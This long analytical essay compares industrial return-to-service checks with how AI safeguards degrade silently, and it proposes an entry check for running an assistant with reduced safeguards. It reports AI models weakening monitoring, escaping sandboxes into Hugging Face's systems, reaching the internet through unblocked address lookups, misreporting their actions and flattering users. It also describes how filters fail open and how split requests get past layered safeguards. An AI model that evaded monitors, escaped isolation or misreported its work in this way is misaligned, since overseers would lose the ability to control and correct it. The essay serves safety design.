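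The official investigation traced the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a lever that technicians moved to test it, and a padlock held the lever in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could settle in a position that disabled the switch. The supplier hadn't made this clear to the firm that installed and maintained the switch, or to the depot's operator. People could easily assume the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and nobody had fitted one on Tank 912.

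A technician could therefore test the switch, see it work and leave it disabled. The test showed only that the switch worked while the technician was holding the lever. A return-to-service check would have caught this only if whoever wrote it knew what position the lever had to be in.

The bypass permits and time limits used in process plants could not have helped directly, because nobody had decided to bypass anything. The staff believed the tank had two working protections, though they had good reason to doubt the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the maintenance contractor. They didn't always log the fault, and the contractor never fixed it permanently.

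If the depot had treated operating with an unreliable gauge as a degraded state, staff would have had to ask what else would stop an overflow, and the answer was the switch. Asking might not have revealed the missing padlock, but it would have given staff a reason to examine the switch in its normal position and to watch deliveries more closely. Instead, they treated each episode as a nuisance and kept relying on the switch as a second protection without having verified it.

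Regulators warned other sites about the switch in 2006. The investigation board recommended that large petrol tanks have automatic overfill protection independent of the gauge, with regular tests of the whole system from sensor to valve. In 2010 a court fined five companies, including the firms that supplied and maintained the switch.

### What accidents leave out

In each case, a fairly simple check could have exposed the problem or at least improved the chances of finding it.

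| Accident | Kind of failure | Check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Spanair 5022 | Wrong diagnosis | Test the take-off warning before every flight |
| Piper Alpha | Lost information | Look for every open permit on pump A before starting it |
| Three Mile Island | Failed restoration | Have a second person confirm both valve positions after the test |
| Buncefield | Undeclared state | Inspect the switch as technicians normally left it |

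Only the first two accidents followed a deliberate decision to use equipment that had just been under repair or investigation. At Three Mile Island and Buncefield, the hidden fault was present during normal operation, and an entry check would have found it only if staff had been about to take other equipment out of service. Both sites needed better checks after tests, and regular inspections that didn't depend on a planned outage.

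These checks look obvious partly because the inquiries have already identified the fault. Before each accident, staff would have had to choose them from hundreds of equally quick checks. Hindsight also makes warning signs, such as the missing signatures on Piper Alpha, look like causes. The inquiry's findings about that one platform can't show how often other platforms had equally careless paperwork and no explosion.

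These accidents are also poor evidence of how common simultaneous failures are. Every case involved at least two, such as the gauge and the switch at Buncefield, but a single failure in a redundant system usually causes no accident and therefore no inquiry.

Successful checks are even less visible. When a take-off warning works, the crew corrects the settings and the flight continues, so few people outside the cockpit hear about it. In a NASA database, CIAIAC found 52 reports of pilots who received such a warning and did not have an accident. Reporting is voluntary, so there must have been others.

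A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose plants begin 10,000 planned outages, and in 100 of them the remaining train has a hidden fault. An entry check finds 80 of the faults, and the other 20 outages go ahead with no working train. If the safety system is needed during one in 20 of those outages, there will be one accident. Without the check, all 100 outages would have gone ahead, with about five accidents. The inquiry into the one accident would correctly find that the check had failed, even though the check had prevented about four others.

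## How AI systems lose safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says its members combine several kinds of protection in layers. AI developers rarely protect a model with identical copies of one safeguard. Some layers apply to chatbots, and others mainly to *agents*, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser.

| Layer | What it does | How it could degrade silently |
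|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its task | A later round of training weakens the refusals |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and harmful answers | New kinds of harmful request appear that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Monitoring | Searches conversations or agents' actions for signs of trouble | Engineers launch a new service without connecting it to the monitor |
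| Restricted access | Limits who can use the model and what the model can reach | A customer's exemption outlasts the project that justified it |
| Human response | Investigates alerts, stops jobs and suspends accounts | Alerts arrive faster than staff can read them |

These layers take the place of trains, but most of them can't perform the whole safety function alone. A monitor that only raises alerts has no effect unless someone acts on them, so monitoring and human response are more like the sensor and valve on a petrol tank, where losing either disables the function. Restricted access mainly reduces the number of demands on the safety system.

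A filter handles every request, while an emergency pump may go unused for months. A broken filter can still be hard to notice, because few requests are harmful and a filter that has stopped blocking anything looks much like a working one that has received no harmful requests that day. People who want to misuse a model also search for gaps in its safeguards, so a short outage may attract more harmful requests than usual.

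### Why the layers fail together

Suppose safety training fails to stop one harmful request in 100, and a filter misses one in 20. If these failures are independent, one harmful request in 2,000 gets past both. But if the filter misses half of the requests that get past the training, one in 200 gets past both, an effect like common-cause failure in pumps. Switching off the filter would then only double the number of harmful requests that succeed, because the filter was adding much less protection than the company thought.

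An AI system's safeguards are likely to share some weaknesses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people can sometimes get past both safety training and filters by splitting a harmful request into steps that look innocent. Many filters are *classifiers*, AI models that judge whether a text is harmful, and a classifier can be a copy of the model it checks. Even separate models may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar examples.

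Changing one layer can also weaken another. Some monitors use *probes*, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model, so upgrading the model can degrade a monitor that nobody has changed. Filters can also change unexpectedly. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that Amazon automatically updates the models behind its filters, and recommends that customers keep testing.

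Shared infrastructure is another weak point. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineering blog post, says companies often give filters much less computing capacity than the main model, so a surge in traffic overloads the filters first. The same surge could also produce more alerts than people can read.

Unlike a pump, an AI agent can tamper with the systems that monitor it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

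### Reducing safeguards on purpose

Developers sometimes have to test a model without its filters to measure the model alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this when it tested whether they could run a political influence campaign without human help. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task with their training and safeguards in place. With the safeguards removed, two models completed more than half of the tasks.

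Testing AI models without their usual safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the classifiers and automatic reviews that protect its public products. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

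OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The tests removed safeguards while encouraging the models to look for security weaknesses. Nuclear planners avoid a similar overlap by postponing switchyard work during a diesel outage.

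OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

Developers may also relax safeguards for trusted customers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines. It suggests identity checks and extra monitoring to compensate, but notes that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for customers who handle classified information. Such a customer could have a less restricted model and little monitoring. The main protection would then be limits on who can access the model, and a stolen password would defeat much of that protection.

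An AI system can also lose a safeguard during repairs. If an update makes a filter block ordinary medical questions, engineers may want to switch it off while they fix it. It is safer to run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic and examine where they disagree before switching over. The website tianpan.co recommends this for any change to a filter.

Monitoring also costs money and can slow responses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that smaller monitoring models are cheaper but may be less accurate. A company might save money by checking only some conversations. If it checks a random 10%, it has a 90% chance of missing misuse that appears in only one conversation, but only a 12% chance of missing misuse that appears in each of 20. If it skips a whole category of work, it will miss even repeated misuse there.

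Switching to a *fallback model*, which takes over when the main one is overloaded, can reduce safeguards in a less obvious way. The fallback provides redundancy for keeping the service running, but if it is an older model, its safety training may be weaker, and probes built for the main model may not work on it. The service then appears to have recovered while the system is in a degraded state.

### Failing open and failing closed

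If a filter stops responding, a system that *fails open* lets waiting requests through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* stops them. According to tianpan.co, few teams know which their system does, because it usually depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors.

Commercial products differ in what they do by default when a filter fails. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a link to Amazon's filters that fails closed, rejecting a request if the filter fails or takes more than five seconds. Customers can set it to let requests continue unmoderated instead. A gateway from the data company Redpanda also fails closed. A filter library from the software company Mend fails open by default, letting the request continue and recording that the check failed to run. A developer who replaces one product with another could therefore switch from failing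 closed to failing open without realising it.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and its filter is down 0.1% of the time, or about a minute and a half each day. If the filter fails open, about 1,000 requests a day go unchecked. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an average of one harmful request goes unchecked every ten days. That may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mainly catches passwords that users paste in by accident, but probably not for a chatbot that children use. This average assumes that harmful requests are no more common during outages, which may be wrong if an attacker can overload the filter.

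If a system fails closed, it blocks every request when its filter is down, so a filter outage takes down the whole product. tianpan.co describes a typical case in which a filter timed out and every user's request failed for 40 minutes, although the main model was working. Attackers can exploit this too. The post cites research in which short strings of text made Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, wrongly block more than 97% of the requests that contained them.

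A middle course is to fall back on a simpler check, such as a search for forbidden patterns, and to alert staff whenever a request bypasses the main filter. But these arrangements work only if the software detects that the filter has failed. If a faulty update makes the filter label everything safe, even a system designed to fail closed will let everything through. Staff could find this fault by regularly sending the filter requests that it should block.

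### Six weeks of faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) doesn't report that any safeguard failed, but the case is relevant to safeguards because the faults got past checks that included standard performance tests, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups.

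The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

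A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find with an ordinary test. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If eight questions go to the wrong server and half of those answers change from right to wrong, the model gets four fewer right. The number of correct answers would typically vary by about 13 by chance. Anthropic's evaluations were noisy too, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A test that didn't run on the live system couldn't have detected the wrong routing.

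The other two faults appeared in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other interfered with how the model chose its next word. Anthropic's engineers had exposed that fault by removing a temporary fix from December 2024. They thought they had solved the underlying problem, but the fix had also been hiding this deeper fault.

Users' complaints revealed the problems, but at first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic finished correcting the routing fault on its own platform on 16 September, six weeks after it appeared. It also developed more sensitive evaluations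 and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system.

Complaints are much less reliable for detecting lost safeguards than for detecting ordinary faults. A customer who gets broken code has a reason to report it, but someone who gets help with a harmful request that the model should have refused does not.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. Flattery mainly reduces quality, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which made it less protective of users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT praised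 their hunger.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.

One cause was probably that training and the trials shared a bias. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, and it also used such ratings to judge the trials. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, the bias that made the model more sycophantic would also have made the trial results look better. Checking the update against more of these ratings wouldn't have solved the problem.

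OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. As with outages at a nuclear plant, approving each change separately didn't show that they were safe together.

The rollout began on 24 April, and by 27 April OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The loss therefore lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

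### Safeguards that may be missing from the developer interface

Companies often build products on an AI model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model. These products get the model's safety training but may lack the safeguards that the model's developer added to its own app.

Before the US elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools on questions from voters. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one answer in three. In one case, it gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

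Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used the API. In April the company had described election safeguards specific to the Claude.ai app, including instructions on political neutrality and a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The researchers said they had separately compared answers from the API and the web version and found them similar.

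The banner gives voters a chance to discover an error such as a wrong deadline, so losing it is a loss of protection, while the error itself is a loss of quality. If the researchers' comparison is right, Claude's app probably gave inaccurate answers too, and missing safeguards don't explain most of the errors. But the banner could still have helped people who used the app, even without making Claude's answers more accurate.

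Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been inactive, so it isn't clear whether any protection was lost or, if it was, for how long. The difference between the app and the API wasn't new. In 2024 an Anthropic representative told Proof News that the company's election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API's controls later. In 2026 an outside test, rather than a fault alarm, drew attention to the difference. An app that a developer had built without these safeguards would have had no outage to report, because nothing in it had stopped working.

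## Checks that AI developers and regulators already require

Since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI has introduced several checks, mostly for its own research, that resemble parts of an industrial entry check. Other developers' published policies, and the laws that refer to them, focus on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

### How OpenAI restarted its research

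After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters in jobs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it later restored more limited code execution and assessed each job individually before letting it resume. The new standard included stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that several jobs shared. Because the models had escaped through weaknesses in shared infrastructure, this addressed a common cause of failure as well as the risks in individual jobs.

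On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the higher of two thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model at the lower threshold, High, must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. The company paused internal work on Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that Astra jobs would stay paused until staff moved them to environments that met the new standard.

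OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour.

Safety and alignment research moved to the secure environments first. Nuclear plants similarly decide in advance which equipment to restore first. Starting with safety research makes particular sense here because it could supply evidence needed before the other jobs resumed.

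The compensating measure for much of this work is closer monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

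OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, or about $200,000 for a job that would otherwise use $1 million of computing. The percentage varies between jobs, but the extra cost is large enough to give a research team a reason to ask for an exemption.

On 20 September, a research model used internet address lookups, which the network restrictions failed to block, to reach an outside chatbot. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitor raised an alert after about 12 minutes and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically.

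The monitor raised an alert and somebody saw it, but the delay left the safeguard incomplete. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for a document that it thinks developers should have to complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the document would be a safety case like those for offshore platforms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes that standard as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

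IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposal for approving a training run. Several senior people, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for any incident in their performance reviews. This is stricter than many bypass permits, which need only one supervisor's signature. But reviewers who read the same document can miss the same gap, so some of the evidence in the safety case needs to come from outside the team that wants to start the run.

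Another guideline is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work, so that they can undo its effects if they discover the problem late. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw the model but leave its mistakes in the models it had helped to train. Tracing these uses resembles the first part of an industrial check, which is to identify everything that an outage affects.

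The guidelines also propose pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That rule alone would not have helped on 20 September, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes. A safer rule would pause the run unless someone had ruled out a real problem, which is closer to what OpenAI announced in August.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a useful suggestion because a developer that ignores blocked attempts can't tell how often it depends on the safeguard.

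The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They don't apply when staff or customers use the finished model.

### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that enforces some of these decisions in software. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's software asks Control Room for an identification number. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
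2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses every further request.

The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because engines store recent permissions for a short time instead of sending a query for each of a very large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

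Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance that research models may not run without this safeguard, which in effect sets the allowed time without it to zero.

This check is an engineered control, like an interlock that keeps a valve shut until the right key is in place. OpenAI put it in the inference engines because research teams constantly write and change their own job software, which might contain mistakes. A job may keep running after Control Room stops it, but it can't get anything more from the model. The protection depends on every request passing through an approved engine, so OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that bypass the check.

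The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor orders the stop. OpenAI's August rules allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and that order, so eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the longest allowed response by only 1%. Letting the monitor stop a job by itself saves far more time, but every false alarm would then interrupt someone's research. OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

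Control Room also can't check whether an approved safety case is still true. If the case for a job relies on a monitor that has silently stopped working, Control Room will keep authorising the job's requests.

### Reviews before research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances from one to the next. In research, models run in *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit what they can reach. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, the public or other organisations can use them.

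OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how a model will behave. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach the internet. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and source code. Isolation then protects much less, and OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

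These reviews resemble the rules on mode changes at a nuclear plant, except that the plant's rules also require specific actions if equipment fails after start-up. According to OpenAI's description, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage. The description doesn't specify which protection could be missing at each stage, or for how long.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking permission. The cancellation shows that OpenAI is sometimes willing to give up a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that was otherwise excellent, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra would not have been good for users anyway.

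OpenAI's own staff and leaders make most of these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. In November it also announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved.

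OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's objection is especially relevant to silent degradation. At Piper Alpha, a technician's complaint was a better guide to how the permit system was working than the official reports were, and an assessor who meets only approved employees may never hear such a complaint.

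### Other developers' frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers publish policies that link safeguards to what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these policies as they stood in December 2025.

The two main parts of Anthropic's policy at that date were "Capability Thresholds", which determined when the company had to strengthen its protections, and matching "Required Safeguards", which set the standard for those protections. One threshold was an AI model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of mass casualties.

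Google DeepMind's policy set "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It had separate levels for misuse, speeding up AI research and *misalignment* (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

Both policies tell the developer when to add protection, which is reasonable as models become more capable, but a developer also needs to know when it may remove protection. METR identifies nine common elements in the 12 policies, including protection against model theft and the timing of tests. All 12 policies describe safeguards for models in use, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements covers operating temporarily with a weakened safeguard.

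Under its framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements in one case, when a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. With these conditions, the clause somewhat resembles an entry in an airline's minimum equipment list, but the trigger is a competitor's behaviour rather than a fault or a repair, and OpenAI's description of the clause includes no time limit and no substitute for the relaxed requirements.

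In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more than it publishes, or less. They also depend on the researchers' judgement. The specific findings are more useful than the totals:

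- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.
- They tended to promise that they would develop safeguards later, instead of specifying them in advance.
- All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each threshold for a dangerous capability with a measurable threshold for the safeguards against it. For example, if a model has a given capability, its filter must stop at least a stated share of harmful requests. The safeguard threshold corresponds to the performance standard for an offshore fire pump. Without one, staff may not be able to agree whether a filter that has become somewhat worse counts as degraded.

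### What the law requires when a safeguard is weakened

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause very widespread harm. These companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to adopt a written safety framework and define measurable levels of risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework.

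OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to both. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. When it accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions that might make that justification invalid. If OpenAI listed the loss of an important filter as one of those conditions, staff would know that a failure of that filter reopened the decision to release the model. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to do this for every safeguard, and it covers internal use in only some cases.

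The two laws treat later changes differently. Under the EU code, a company must update its risk report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering a model acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before that change reaches the market. This comes close to an entry check, but it is less clear how the code treats a filter that runs in separate software, because switching the filter off may leave the model unchanged.

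California's law gives developers 30 days after making a material change to their framework to publish the new version and explain the change, so they can remove a protection before explaining why. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Removing a filter might be a violation if the framework promises that particular filter, but it would be much harder to challenge if the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards. The law may therefore give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

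### A car that refuses to switch on

Automated driving has more explicit rules about operating with a fault. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without the driver's constant attention.

The driver can switch the system on only if every condition on a fixed list is met. The driver must be belted in and available to take over, the car must be on a suitable road, and the system must have passed a self-check with no fault that affects its safe operation. The device that records when the system is driving must also work. A broken recorder can therefore prevent automated driving from starting, even though the recorder plays no part in steering or braking.

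If a fault develops later, the system asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can begin slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin slowing immediately.

The regulation specifies the substitute, the time allowed and what happens when that time runs out. The substitute is the weak part, because a driver who has been reading emails may need most of the ten seconds to understand the traffic. Similarly, an operator at a petrol tank may be a poor replacement for an automatic trip.

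| Part of an entry check | OpenAI's research jobs | Developers' release policies | UN rules for automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the state | A safety case for each job that uses agents | Mainly what the model can do | Faults and unsuitable conditions |
| Confirm that it is permitted | No model output without an approved case | Safeguards must be sufficient | Fixed list of conditions |
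| Verify what remains | Models try to break out of the sandbox | Tests, usually before release | Automatic self-check |
| Add compensating measures | Closer monitoring, no internet access | Extra safeguards if the risk is too high | The driver takes over |
| Obtain authorisation | Senior leaders, each with a proposed veto | Usually the company's leaders | The driver, if the car allows it |
| Start the clock | 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert | Rarely stated | At least 10 seconds before a normal stop |
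| Restore and prove | Job-by-job assessment after a pause | Rarely stated | The conditions must hold again |

OpenAI's 30-minute clock starts when a model appears to misbehave, whereas a nuclear plant's allowed time starts when equipment goes out of service. OpenAI's clock therefore doesn't start if the monitor stops working and nobody notices.

Most AI developers' rules address whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient when a model is released. They seldom specify which safeguard may be missing afterwards, for how long, and what must take its place. An engineer who needs to switch off a faulty filter may therefore be unable to tell from the policy whether the service can stay online while the filter is off.

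### When to resume after a pause

Before the events of August, OpenAI had already ended one pause in its internal use of a model designed for long tasks. It had withdrawn the model after the model got around its sandbox. On 20 July, OpenAI explained why it had restored limited access. Staff had replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system running. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. The company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

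This was a real return-to-service check, and replaying known failures is a good way to begin one. But OpenAI didn't state how many cases it replayed or what result would have kept the model offline. If it had replayed 20 cases and the monitor had missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14%. Replaying known failures also provides little evidence about new ones. A day later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The tests involved ran without the safeguards, so evidence that the safeguards worked in ordinary use didn't apply to them.

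Critics also object more broadly that the Preparedness Framework's rule for pausing development is circular. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, development must stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI hasn't published that standard. Even if the company followed its process perfectly, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had resumed too early. The critics want developers to publish the criteria before a pause, when nobody yet knows which model or release date the criteria will delay.

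Developers reply that they don't yet know enough to write fixed criteria. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change as it learns, and is working on a framework to turn them into settled practice. It also cites the delays it has accepted as evidence that the requirements have force. Stelling and colleagues criticize discretionary wording but accept that it may be pragmatic while the technical questions are so uncertain.

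The uncertainty is a better reason to revise criteria often than to publish none. The allowed times for American reactors also began as judgements, but because regulators wrote them down, the industry and the NRC could argue about particular numbers and change them. OpenAI's condition for restarting its largest training run is more evidence of alignment, with no number that outsiders could dispute.

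## Designing an entry check for an AI system with reduced safeguards

The entry check proposed here is for a company that runs a public AI assistant and sometimes has to switch off one of the assistant's safeguards. The time limits and miss rates are invented, and nobody has tried the check.

### Matching the safeguards to the model

The central rule is that the company must detect a mismatch between what a model can do and what the active safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule and identifies the mismatch as a hazard. The paper applies three methods of hazard analysis from other industries to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent.

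The rule was meant for a model that becomes too capable for its safeguards, but it works just as well when the model stays the same and a safeguard fails. If the filter breaks, the company has to restore it or cut back what the assistant does and whom it serves.

Someone needs the authority to reduce the use of an AI system. In developers' published policies and the related laws, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but none that can reduce it. Companies may have such a person without saying so. In the proposed check, an on-call safety lead from outside the product team can restrict the service immediately, without anyone's agreement, but switching off a safeguard takes two people. Similarly, under the US nuclear plant security regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, an operator in one alarm station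 can't change the status of an intrusion detector without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other.

Permission also has to expire when the facts behind it change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was not based on measurable criteria. In the meantime, the company would be trying to improve planning and other useful abilities that also make scheming easier.

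Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the model version, setting and capability level for which a safety case holds, and the events that require a new assessment. They warn that without such a mechanism, even a well-built case "degrades silently". Each condition in the proposed check therefore covers one model version with a fixed set of products and tools, and lapses if any of these change.

Both studies relied mainly on public documents. Carlucci and colleagues didn't confirm that the hazards they describe occur at any real company, and Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind. The studies give good reasons for these rules but no evidence that the rules reduce silent degradation.

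### Reduced-margin conditions for a public assistant

The assistant in this example has a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and a monitor that searches conversations and alerts staff, who can suspend accounts. The company keeps 200 dangerous test requests to check both safeguards.

| Safeguard missing | Permitted? | Check on what remains | Compensating measure | Who approves | Allowed time | Proof of restoration |
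|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
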